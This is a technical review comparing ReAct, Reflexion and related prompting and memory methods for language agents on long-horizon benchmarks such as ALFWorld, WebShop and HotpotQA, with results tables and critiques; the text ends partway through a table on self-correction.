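# Prompting and memory methods for language agents on long tasks: ReAct, Reflexion, ADaPT, ExpeL and Agent Workflow Memory compared

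## Long tasks, language agents and the tests used

A language agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment such as a website, a text game, a search engine or a folder of code. A program shows the model the current state of the environment (the observation), the model writes an action such as a click or a search query, and the program carries out the action and shows the model the result. The cycle repeats until the model issues a stop command or reaches a step limit. On long-horizon tasks, where many steps depend on one another, agents tend to get stuck in loops, lose track of what they were doing, stop too early or repeat earlier mistakes. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers proposed several remedies that don't alter the model itself, only the text it reads and the order in which a program calls it. Five well-known ones are ReAct, Reflexion, ADaPT, ExpeL and Agent Workflow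 Memory (AWM).

### The loop and the prompt

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives a notation for the loop. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in the context cₜ. The context is the record so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). A trial is one complete attempt at a task, and a trajectory is the full record of a trial.

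Something from forty steps ago can affect the model's next action only if it is still in the text the model is given, and that text has to fit into the context window, the limited amount a model can process at once. Observations are often long. The web pages in *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), collected from real sites, have 1,135 elements on average, so a smaller model filters each page before the main model processes it. Designers also cut the history. The first agents run on the test websites in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) received only the goal, the current page and the previous action.

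Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes in response to a text. Further training can make the model a better agent by changing those weights. The five methods leave the weights fixed and change the prompt instead, usually by including few-shot examples, which are worked examples that show the model what to do. Yao and colleagues prompted PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with between one and six examples, each a trajectory written by a person. The trained agent they used as a baseline on household tasks had learned from about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task.

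Prompting is cheap, people can read and edit the changes they make, and it works on models whose weights the user cannot access. However, the model may not act on the text. Prompting also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so for the model to do better next time, a program has to save some text and put it back into the prompt.

### Why length hurts

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps all succeed with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 37% of the time, and its chance of an error-free run falls below 50% at 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it completes 100 steps 90% of the time and its chance stays above 50% until about 690 steps, so cutting the error rate by a factor of ten allows tasks roughly ten times as long for the same chance of success.

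Real scores show a similar effect. The best step-by-step performer that Deng and colleagues tested, a fine-tuned Flan-T5-XL, chose the right action at 52.0% of steps on new tasks but completed only 5.2% of those tasks in full. Tasks in the dataset average 7.3 actions. With these two averages, the formula gives a completion rate of 0.8%, well below the real one. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which is usually false. The likely reason for the gap is that errors cluster in hard tasks, leaving short, easy ones free of mistakes.

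The formula also treats every error as fatal, which matters more. An agent that opens the wrong drawer can close it and open another. If the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do damage, its effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.99, repairing half of all errors raises the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%.

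An experiment by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) in *ALFWorld*, a text game about household chores, illustrates how much repair can help. When their trained agent always issued the command it rated most likely, it got stuck repeating commands that had failed. Letting it try other wordings after a failure raised its success rate from 22% to 37% in unfamiliar rooms and from 19% to 40% in familiar ones. Errors can also cause more errors, because the model reads any false statement left in its context at every later step. Success on a long task therefore depends on the rate of errors that stay unrepaired, and pⁿ is a fair guide only where repair is impossible.

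### Four ways long runs fail

Persistence, for an agent, means continuing to make progress on a goal over many steps without looping, losing the goal or stopping early.

Looping is the repetition of actions that have already failed. In ALFWorld, this happens partly because a failed command returns only a message that nothing happens. The context barely changes, so a model that always picks its most likely output tends to pick the same one again. Yao and colleagues also saw looping in question answering, where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, and they suspected the same cause. Loops are easy to detect from outside the model. Zhou and colleagues stopped a run when the agent repeated an action more than three times on the same observation or produced three invalid actions in a row.

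An agent loses the goal or the state when its actions no longer fit its task or its actual situation. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a common version in ALFWorld, in which the agent acts as though it holds an object it never picked up, continues for many steps, and cannot backtrack to the mistake. *ADAPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023) attributes some of the trouble to the record of a long trajectory, which contains much that is irrelevant to the next action and can distract the model.

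Stopping early was the most striking error on WebArena, where GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Much of this came from an instruction to answer "N/A" if the agent believed the task could not be done. When Zhou and colleagues removed the instruction, the same model's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but it recognised only 44.44% of the truly impossible tasks, down from 77.78%. An agent can also stop early by settling for a poor result. *WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a simulated shopping site, an agent trained partly by reinforcement learning visited fewer than five pages before buying, compared with 11.3 for expert human shoppers. Asked for blackout shades of a particular size, it searched once, opened one product and bought it without choosing a size.

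The last failure, in which an agent repeats a mistake it made on an earlier task, is visible only across tasks. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) attribute this to agents solving each task separately and so carrying nothing over from past successes and failures. The WebArena results fit that account. Its tasks come from templates, with about three variations on each, and GPT-4 completed every variation for only four of the 61 templates that Zhou and colleagues examined. But some of the inconsistency arises because variations differ in difficulty. For example, copying one code repository is easier than copying all of a company's repositories.

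### Three spans of memory

Information can carry over within one trial, between trials of the same task, or between different tasks.

Within a trial, the context carries information from one step to the next. ReAct has the model write short thoughts between its actions, which stay in the context as notes on the goal and progress. ADaPT lets the model attempt the whole task first and splits it into sub-tasks only after a failure, passing along a few facts, such as what the agent is holding.

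Between trials the environment resets and the context is cleared, so anything the agent needs to keep must be saved separately. After a failed trial, Reflexion has the model write a short reflection on why it failed and what to do next time, then adds the reflection to the prompt for the next trial. Memory can carry over from one trial to the next only where the agent can attempt the task again. Zhou and colleagues can restore one of their websites in a minute or less, but nobody can undo the effect of a sent email on its recipient.

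Cross-task memory is text that an agent writes during some tasks and reads during later, different ones. ExpeL draws general rules in plain language, called insights, from trajectories on practice tasks and adds them to the prompt for new tasks. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) extracts workflows from past tasks and adds those to the prompt. A workflow is a reusable routine with placeholders instead of specific values. Both methods depend on new tasks being somewhat similar to old ones.

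Papers use the term "long-term memory" in different ways. Shinn and colleagues use it for reflections that serve one task over several trials, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, use it for knowledge and skills that an agent stores for reuse across interactions.

### The tests

Researchers have tested the five methods mostly on six benchmarks, usually by success rate, the share of tasks completed in full. What counts as "in full" varies considerably.

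**ALFWorld** is a household game in which the agent reads a description of a room and types commands, for example to go to a shelf, open a drawer or heat an egg. Its six types of task ask the agent to place an object somewhere, place two of them, examine one under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool one before putting it away. The agent succeeds if the object ends up in the required state and place. The standard test set has 134 games, set in rooms that do not appear in the training games. A game can have more than 50 locations, and Yao and colleagues note that even an expert policy may need over 50 steps. Papers set their own step limits. Shinn and colleagues limited trials to 30 actions, whereas Prasad and colleagues allowed their plain ReAct agent 60, so two scores on the same 134 games are not necessarily comparable.

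**WebShop** is the simulated shop, with 1.18 million real products. An instruction describes an item in everyday language, including a price ceiling, and the agent has to search, compare, choose options such as colour and size, and buy. The reward for a purchase is

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within the limit) / (attributes required + options required + 1),

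where r_type is a factor that falls when the product is of the wrong kind. Success requires r = 1, though any product that meets the description will do. Papers often report a "score" as well, the average reward times 100, which gives credit for near misses. The full test has 500 instructions, but Shinn and colleagues and Prasad and colleagues used 100. Expert shoppers succeeded 59.6% of the time, and their visits ranged from 4 pages to 114.

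**HotpotQA** (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions built from Wikipedia, most of which require facts from two articles. One question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died shortly before the album "Apple" came out. Answering it requires identifying the singer, Andrew Wood, and then finding his earlier group, Malfunkshun. Yao and colleagues turned HotpotQA into an agent test by withholding the articles and giving the model three actions: search for a page, look up a phrase on it, and finish with an answer. They capped runs at seven steps because they found that more did not help. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer. In a hand-checked sample of ReAct's failures, 29% were correct answers that did not exactly match the reference.

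**TextCraft** is a crafting game that Prasad and colleagues wrote using recipes from the video game Minecraft. The agent can fetch raw materials, craft an item from its ingredients, and check its inventory. Some ingredients must themselves be crafted, so recipes form trees, which are two to four levels deep in the test set. The prompt lists the recipes the agent needs along with up to ten irrelevant ones. The agent succeeds when the target item enters its inventory. The paper gives the test set size as 200 tasks, but its counts by depth add up to 211, with only 11 tasks at depth four.

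**WebArena** consists of working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, plus tools such as a map. Its 812 tasks include finding out when a customer last bought shampoo and deleting a particular reviewer's comments. A program checks the answer or the final state of the site, regardless of the steps the agent took. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of the tasks, taking 110 seconds on average. Zhou and colleagues allowed agents up to 30 steps per task. Two GPT-4 agents that Wang and colleagues compared averaged 5.9 and 7.9 steps.

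**Mind2Web** uses recordings instead of live sites. It has 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, each with the sequence of actions that a person took. At every step, the agent sees the recorded page and predicts the next action. A step counts as correct if both the page element and the operation match the recording, and a task counts as correct only if every step does. Because the pages come from the recording, an agent cannot go off course, recover from an error or take another valid route. *ScribeAgent* (2024) points out that an agent is marked wrong for choosing an element that does the same thing as the recorded one but sits deeper in the page's code. Many papers report the step success rate on Mind2Web, which measures correct steps rather than completed tasks.

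Nearly all of these tasks are short by the standards of 2026. Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of recent agent benchmarks in general, and contrast them with coding, research and computer use, where the material an agent has to handle exceeds its context window. This difference in length affects how far the results carry over to longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and never repairs an error will complete 93% of seven-step tasks, but only about one in 23,000 tasks of a thousand steps.

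## ReAct: writing out thoughts between actions

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", has a language model write short thoughts between its actions, keeping both in the same record. It is the simplest of the five methods, and Reflexion, ADaPT and ExpeL all run it inside their own procedures. Before it appeared in October 2022, most researchers worked on reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it cannot look anything up, so one false fact early on can make the rest of its reasoning wrong. In other systems, a model chose actions without writing any reasoning.

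### How a thought works

An agent normally picks each action from a fixed set A. In ALFWorld, A contains commands such as "open fridge 1". Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to

Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the space of language, meaning any text at all. An action from L is a thought. A command from A adds itself and the next observation to the context. When the agent writes a thought âₜ, the environment stays as it was and returns nothing, and the context becomes

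cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ).

In practice, the program that runs ALFWorld answers every thought with "OK."

A thought can therefore help only by changing what the model reads next. Without one, the model has to work out from a long record what it has done, what it is holding and what remains, while producing only the few words of a command. Once it has written that it must now go to the sink and clean the knife, the right command follows from the last line of the context. A false thought can mislead the model in the same way.

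The space of possible thoughts, L, is unlimited, so an agent would struggle to learn from scratch which thoughts are worth writing. Yao and colleagues instead rely on a large pretrained model and a few examples in which a person wrote down their thoughts while solving a task. In ALFWorld, these thoughts split up the goal, record which parts are finished, name the next sub-goal and identify likely places to find an object.

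How often the model writes a thought depends on the task. In question answering, which mainly requires reasoning, the model writes a thought before every action (dense thoughts). In ALFWorld and WebShop, where a task can take dozens of commands, the examples contain thoughts only where they matter most (sparse thoughts), and the model determines when to write one.

### One game with and without thoughts

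Yao and colleagues introduce the method with an ALFWorld game about a pepper shaker. Without thoughts, the agent tries to take the shaker from a sink that does not contain it and keeps issuing impossible commands, even though the contents of the sink are in its context. With thoughts, it starts by writing a plan and listing likely places to look. At its eighth action, it notes its progress and moves on to the next part of the plan.

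The ReAct paper includes the full record of a similar game, in which the agent has to put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent begins with two thoughts, a plan (find, clean, place) and a list of likely places for a knife. It visits six cabinets, three drawers and two countertops before it finds one. It writes that it needs to take the knife and takes it, then writes that it needs to clean the knife at the sink and does so. Finally, it writes that the knife belongs on a countertop, and finishes the game after 16 commands and five thoughts.

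Without thoughts, the agent has the knife after three commands. It then walks to a countertop and tries to clean the knife with the sink, which is somewhere else, so nothing happens. It tries to pick up a second knife, tries to pick up the first one from where it used to lie, then goes back and tries to clean it again. It repeats this cycle of six commands until the record ends.

In this game, the thoughts did not help the search. The ReAct agent planned to check each place in turn, but it walked up to six closed cabinets and drawers without opening any of them, and it found the knife because it happened to lie in the open. The line it wrote just after picking up the knife made the difference by naming the sink as the next place to go.

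### Results with PaLM

The main results come from PaLM-540B, which Google has since retired, and are now mostly of historical interest. As a control, Yao and colleagues used action-only prompts, made from the same example trajectories with the thoughts deleted. (The action-only prompt they print for cleaning tasks still has one thought in it, apparently by oversight. If anything, that should help the control.)

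For ALFWorld, the ReAct paper used three human-written example trajectories for each type of task and put two in the prompt at a time, which gave six prompts. ReAct completed 71% of games with its best prompt, 57% on average and 48% with its worst. The best action-only prompt reached 45%, and the trained baseline agent reached 37%. When prompts used the same examples, adding thoughts raised the success rate by 33% to 90% in relative terms, and by 62% on average, which implies an average success rate of about 35% for the action-only prompts.

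The two methods are closer when scored by task type than they are overall. Each task-type score seems to come from whichever prompt did best on that type, and the unweighted averages of these scores are 75% for ReAct and 64% for action-only prompts. This suggests that the action-only agent depended heavily on which examples it was given, and that the overall gap of 26 points partly reflects an unlucky choice of examples. On tasks that involve placing two objects, where the agent has the most to keep track of, both methods had a best score of 41%.

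On WebShop, ReAct bought a fully correct product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% for an action-only agent and 59.6% for human experts. One instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon banana chips for under $50. The action-only agent opened and bought the first result, a strawberry banana product for $85. The ReAct agent compared three results in writing, picked a suitable one and chose the right options. In its last thought, it wrongly approved the pack of 6, but it then selected the pack of 16 and made the correct purchase. A thought is therefore an imperfect record of what led to an action.

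Yao and colleagues tested whether any text between actions would have helped as much, using a restricted version of ReAct modelled on Inner Monologue, an earlier robot-control system whose "monologue" consists mainly of feedback about the scene and the goal. In its thoughts, the restricted agent could break down the current goal and restate the current sub-goal, but it could not judge whether a sub-goal was complete, choose the next one or suggest where to look. In the knife game, this agent wrote that it needed to find a clean knife, found a dirty one, put it on the countertop without cleaning it and then kept trying to put it there again. Yao and colleagues suspect that the wording led the model to treat the knife as already clean.

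Across all 134 games, the restricted version reached 53% with its best prompt and 48% on average. That average is above the best action-only score of 45%, so just repeating the goal appears to help. Full ReAct did better on five of the six task types. The exception was cleaning, where its best score was 58% and the restricted version's was 68%. Most of the remaining gain therefore seems to come from thoughts that mark a sub-goal as done, pick the next one or use common sense about where things are.

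### Where ReAct fails

ReAct did less well at answering questions. On HotpotQA it scored 27.4%, above actions alone (25.7%) but slightly below chain-of-thought (29.4%), which had no access to Wikipedia. On FEVER, which tests whether a model can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought 56.3%. Small changes in wording can make a FEVER claim false, so looking things up helps more there.

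To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories from each method. Among chain-of-thought's failures, 56% involved made-up facts or reasoning. ReAct's failures included none of these, but 47% were reasoning errors, which include getting stuck in a loop, and 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Most of the rest were correct answers in the wrong form. One question listed nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of a tenth. The agent began looking up the nine one by one, although searching for the show was the obvious choice.

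Looking things up makes reasoning more factual, but it also makes the model depend on the search results. After a bad search, the model had trouble rethinking its approach, and a longer run did not fix this. Only 0.84% of the trajectories that ended in a correct answer used all seven steps, which suggests that an agent without an answer by then was usually stuck. This is an important limit on persistence, because ReAct gives the model room to recognize that it is stuck but doesn't prompt it to check.

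Switching between methods did help. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps, a program sampled 21 chains of thought and took the most common answer. This raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%, compared with 33.4% for sampling alone. The reverse order worked best on FEVER, scoring 64.6%. There, the program sampled first and switched to ReAct if fewer than half of the samples agreed on an answer. In both cases, a rule outside the model determined when to switch.

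ReAct prompting also needs a capable model. With six examples in the prompt, ReAct was the worst of four methods on the smaller PaLM models, which have 8 and 62 billion parameters. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned these models on 3,000 successful trajectories, it became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter one.

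### Do the thoughts do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that the thoughts contribute little, and that ReAct works because its examples closely resemble the test task. They edited the examples in ReAct's ALFWorld prompts without changing the test games. A longer version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added an action-only baseline, more models and the WebShop benchmark.

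Four of the edits matter most here. One gathered all the thoughts in an example into a single plan at the start. Another replaced each thought with a placebo, a stock line about taking a deep breath and working step by step. A third renamed 36 objects and places in the examples, such as changing "cabinet" to "cupboard", but kept the old names in the test game. The last took both examples from a different type of task. The table gives the success rates, in percent, that Bhambri and colleagues report. The two GPT-3.5 models played all 134 games, and the other two played 60.

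| Model | Actions only | ReAct | Plan at start | Placebo | Synonyms | Other task's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 47.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 6.6 |

The results undermine the idea that thoughts have to alternate with actions. All three OpenAI models did better with a single plan at the start, and Claude did only slightly worse, by four games out of 60. But a plan is still written reasoning, and it beat the action-only prompt on every model except GPT-4. Planning once at the start also suits ALFWorld, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that this change to the prompt would not be possible in an environment that changes by itself.

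The evidence on whether the content of the thoughts matters is more mixed than the two papers suggest. The placebo did not lower the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, but it cut Claude's score from 56.6% to 30% and GPT-3.5 Instruct's from 50.7% to 41%. Those are also the two models on which ReAct beat actions alone. This suggests that some models used the thoughts and others did not. I would not rely on the GPT-3.5 Instruct figure, though, because Verma and colleagues gave its ReAct score as 44.7%, which would remove nearly all of ReAct's advantage over actions alone on that model.

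There is also some direct evidence that thoughts can influence actions. In one failing ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the agent then succeeded. Thoughts can also mislead an agent. Bhambri and colleagues print a game in which the agent is holding a pencil that belongs on a shelf. It writes that it needs another shelf because the first is empty, then that it needs an empty shelf because the second already has a mug on it. It never completes the task. Often the command after a thought is invalid, as happened 40% of the time with GPT-3.5 Instruct.

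The strongest result in both papers is that success depends heavily on having examples of the same type of task. With two examples from another type, every model's success rate fell below 7%, although the types share up to 80% of their actions. When GPT-3.5 Instruct had examples of placing one object and had to place two, its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. The simplest remedy was to include one example of each of the six types, which kept scores roughly the same, but this prompt was too long for GPT-3.5 Instruct's context window.

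The synonym test is harder to interpret. Two models performed much worse, and the other two barely changed. ALFWorld accepts only its own names for things, so a model that copies "cupboard" from an example will fail even if its plan is sound.

ReAct needs examples similar to the test task, and Verma and colleagues conclude that this similarity is the true source of its performance. But similarity cannot explain the original gain from thoughts, because the two prompts that Yao and colleagues compared used the same examples. ReAct is also not the only prompt that depends on similar examples. With the plan-at-start prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task.

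The action-only baseline from 2025 is a better argument against ReAct. GPT-4 completed 70.0% of the 60 games without thoughts and 26.7% with them, a difference of 26 games, which is too large to be chance. The gain Yao and colleagues found on PaLM was probably real, but it did not carry over to a stronger model. Formatting may be part of the problem. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt, including the action-only one, because it added explanations to its commands that the game could not parse.

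The WebShop results are less informative because every model scored 8% or lower with every prompt, which left hardly any room for one prompt to beat another. Bhambri and colleagues attribute the low scores to test instructions that did not resemble the examples. That seems unlikely to fully explain them, since the original WebShop prompt contained a single example, about deodorant, for all 500 instructions. An early GPT-3 model scores 35.8% on WebShop on *ReAct Prompting*, the page where Yao and colleagues published their code. A difference in set-up is a more likely cause.

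The original examples contain no mistakes, so they don't show the model how to keep going after one. In another edit, Bhambri and colleagues inserted two failed commands into each example, along with the game's reply that nothing happens. GPT-4's score rose from 26.7% to 60% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 27.6% to 43.3%, while Claude's fell slightly, from 56.6% to 53.3%.

### Models that already reason

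Developers now train many models to reason before they answer and to issue actions as tool calls, structured commands that a program can run directly. Prompting such a model to write thoughts may therefore be redundant. Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Makes LLM Agents Introverted*, tested this on customer service tasks, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes orders or flight bookings in a database. They compared an agent that wrote only actions, as plain text, with one that wrote a ReAct-style thought before each action. The table shows their success rates, in percent, without and with thoughts.

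| Model | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2 → 73.9 | 50.0 → 52.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.0 → 67.8 | 46.9 → 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.7 → 66.4 | 44.9 → 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4 → 64.4 | 60.0 → 60.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73.2 → 69.3 | 52.0 → 56.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 16.5 → 10.4 | 14.0 → 30.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.4 → 22.6 | 34.0 → 40.0 |

The thoughts made almost no difference for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both have built-in reasoning. GPT-5 solved two more retail tasks and one more airline task. Most of the other changes are also small enough to be chance. The clear exception is Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose number of solved retail tasks fell by more than half.

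The way a model issues its actions can matter much more than whether it is prompted to write out thoughts. Gpt-oss-120b completed 16.5% of the retail tasks when it wrote its actions as text and 60.0% when it used tool calls, a far larger gain than any from prompted thoughts in the table.

Li and colleagues also tested a stricter version, in which agents that used tool calls had to call a "think" function before every other action. Scores fell in 17 of 18 comparisons, across six models and three sets of tasks. On the airline tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 58% to 20%. They suggest this happened because agents that had to think told the customer less. In one task, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose, but only if the rest of the order could stay. The agent without forced thinking warned that it could cancel only the whole order, so the customer kept the order. The agent with forced thinking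 left out the warning, and the customer confirmed the cancellation.

Prompting agents to share as much information as possible raised average scores by 1.3 to 2.9 points on three models. Those agents weren't forced to think, so the result supports the claim that sharing information helps, but doesn't show that it would undo the harm from forced thinking. The explanation also applies only when the agent has someone to talk to. When an agent is tidying a simulated kitchen or fixing code on its own, the only drawback of a forced thought may be the extra text.

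The lasting part of ReAct is its loop, in which a model reasons, acts, reads the result and reasons again. An undated note on the course site DAIR.AI Academy says almost every agent still uses this loop, but argues that the software around a model should stop imposing it because models now do it natively. The hand-written examples are also optional, and Yao and colleagues' code page points users to a version without them in the agent-building library LangChain. For a model without built-in reasoning, a prompted thought or an opening plan is still easy to try, but the results for GPT-4 and Qwen3 are a good reason to run the action-only version too.

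## Reflexion: retrying with a written account of the failure

Reflexion gives a ReAct agent that has failed a task a written account of the failure to use in its next trial. Without it, the agent would start that trial with no record of the failed attempt. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning, after reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a model's weights.

### The loop

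Reflexion has three roles (actor, evaluator and self-reflection), and one language model can play all of them with different prompts.

1. The actor attempts the task. On interactive tasks it is a ReAct agent, and trial t produces a trajectory τₜ.
2. The evaluator turns the trajectory into a score, rₜ = Mₑ(τₜ), which is often just success or failure. The evaluator can be the environment, a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model.
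3. After a failure, the self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. A program adds the reflection to a memory. Shinn and colleagues usually kept only the last one to three, so that the prompt would fit into the context window.
5. The environment resets, and the actor starts again with the stored reflections in its prompt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts a trial or the trials run out. Writing the reflection is the hard part because the model may receive only a failure signal after 30 actions, and it must then work out which action was the mistake and what it should have done instead.

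### One game, two trials

ALFWorld signals when a task is complete but never announces a failure, so Shinn and colleagues needed another way to end a hopeless trial. They wrote a rule. A trial fails if the agent repeats the same action and gets the same response for more than three cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. The rule requires no knowledge of the solution. (They also tried asking a language model to judge.)

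In one game from the Reflexion paper, the agent has to examine a mug under a desk lamp. In its first trial, it searches the drawers, finds the mug on desk 1 and picks it up. The game has just listed a lamp on the same desk, but the agent writes that it now needs to find one. It tries to go to desk 1, where it already is, and nothing happens. It then goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, but writes that it has found one. It tries twice to switch the lamp on, and the trial fails.

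The agent writes in its reflection that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that next time it will first go to desk 1, where the lamp was. In the second trial it finishes in three commands by going to desk 1, taking the mug and turning on the lamp.

The diagnosis was wrong. The agent did not need to search in a different order, and in the second trial it still picked up the mug first. The reflection helped because it recorded that the lamp was on desk 1. Shinn and colleagues describe two ways that reflections help in ALFWorld. An agent can search a room over several trials when it has too many places to check in one, as happened here, or it can spot an early mistake in a long trajectory and change its plan.

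### What the scores count

Reflexion became famous for its early results on ALFWorld. With GPT-3 as the backbone, it solved 130 of the 134 games over 12 trials. An agent that retried under the same rule for ending trials, but wrote no reflections, stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials and finished 22 points behind.

The 130 is a cumulative score, meaning that a game counts as solved if the agent solved it in any trial. Such a score can only rise, and it can rise even if the agent learns nothing. If an agent has a probability q of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is

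1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

When q is 30%, the chance of at least one success in twelve tries is nearly 99%. Reflexion's 97% should therefore be compared with the result of an equal number of plain retries, which Shinn and colleagues also ran, rather than with the 71% that ReAct reached in a single trial.

On HotpotQA, Reflexion gave the agent more help. After each trial, a program checked the agent's answer against the reference answer and reported whether it was right. The agent kept trying until it had failed three times in a row. On 100 questions, the ReAct agent's score rose from 30% to 55% with a late GPT-3 model, from 26% to 38% with GPT-3.5 and from 39% to 51% with GPT-4. Plain retries solved none of the questions that the agent had failed the first time.

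Checking each attempt against the reference answer helps in two ways that have little to do with reflection. The agent stops as soon as it is right, so it never replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. It can also rule out wrong answers, so on a multiple-choice question with four options, it will be right by the fourth try if it simply avoids its earlier choices. Elimination helps less on HotpotQA, where most questions have many possible answers, but the benefit of stopping at a correct answer still applies in full. Outside a benchmark, this check is usually unavailable, because a user who already had the reference answer would not need the agent.

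The signal can also be wrong. *MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reran Reflexion and built a variant in which several critics debate each failure. For one question, the agent had to name a brewery headquartered in Escondido, California. It answered "Stone Brewing Co", which the program rejected because the reference answer was "Stone Brewing". By the fifth trial the agent was searching for lists of Escondido breweries, and it ran out of actions without answering.

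Their rerun of ordinary Reflexion on HotpotQA with GPT-3.5 raised the score from 32% to 44%. They compare this unfavourably with the original paper's gain from 34% to 51%. But that paper's appendix shows the same 12-point gain with GPT-3.5, so the replication looks better than they suggest.

### Code, and tests that the model wrote itself

In the programming experiments, the agent had no access to the true answer. It wrote up to six tests of its own, ran its code on them and reflected if any failed. Hidden tests then scored the code it submitted. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, GPT-4's score rose from 80% to 91%.

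Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method on 50 hard HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust.

| Set-up | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, the agent could not tell whether its code already worked, so it kept editing and broke some of it. With tests but no written explanation, it found errors but its fixes did not address them. Each step between scores in the table represents only four problems, so the exact size of the differences means little. But the drop to 52% is consistent with a lot of later evidence.

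On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% GPT-4 scored on its own. Shinn and colleagues attribute the lower score to poor tests that let wrong solutions pass. Solutions that passed the model's own tests were still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

False passes can't fully explain why Reflexion scored below the baseline on MBPP. After a false pass on the first attempt, the agent submits the code it would have submitted anyway, so its score stays at the baseline. To fall below the baseline, other than by chance, it has to break working code, and it is most likely to do that when a correct solution fails a faulty test. Such false alarms were common. On MBPP, 59% of the solutions that failed the model's tests were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues consider false alarms the lesser problem because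 the agent may notice that the test is wrong and keep its code, but the MBPP result suggests that it often didn't.

A reflection can also lead the model to misread the task. The HumanEval function "double_the_difference" should add up the squares of the positive odd integers in a list. In a run that Ozer and colleagues logged, the model's first attempt failed. It then guessed from the name that the function should double the difference between the elements, and rewrote everything to match. They found that the model more often repeated its original misconception. Their method, in which critics debate, raised GPT-3.5's HumanEval score from 76.4% to 82.6% but used about three times as many model calls.

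### Two early failures

Reflexion did not help on WebShop. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving. Its reflections weren't useful either. The researchers argue that searching a shop requires varied and precise queries, whereas in ALFWorld the observations show the agent what it can do. *Retroformer* (2023), which trains the model that writes the reflections, gained only 4 points on WebShop after four retries.

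Reflexion also did not help StarChat-beta, a weak, small open model that scored 26% on HumanEval with and without it, averaged over eight runs. To benefit, a model has to diagnose its failure correctly and then act on the diagnosis, and a model that writes poor code is likely to be poor at both.

### Can a model correct itself?

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known criticism of Reflexion. It defines intrinsic self-correction as a model improving its answer with no outside information, and argues that earlier papers, including Reflexion, reported gains that depended on true-answer labels. To test this, Huang, Chen and colleagues prompted models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. In one version, a program used the true answer to stop the process once the model was right. In the other, the model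 itself determined whether to change its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on school mathematics (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA) and HotpotQA without access to Wikipedia.

| Model and test | First answer | With true-answer signal | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
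| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
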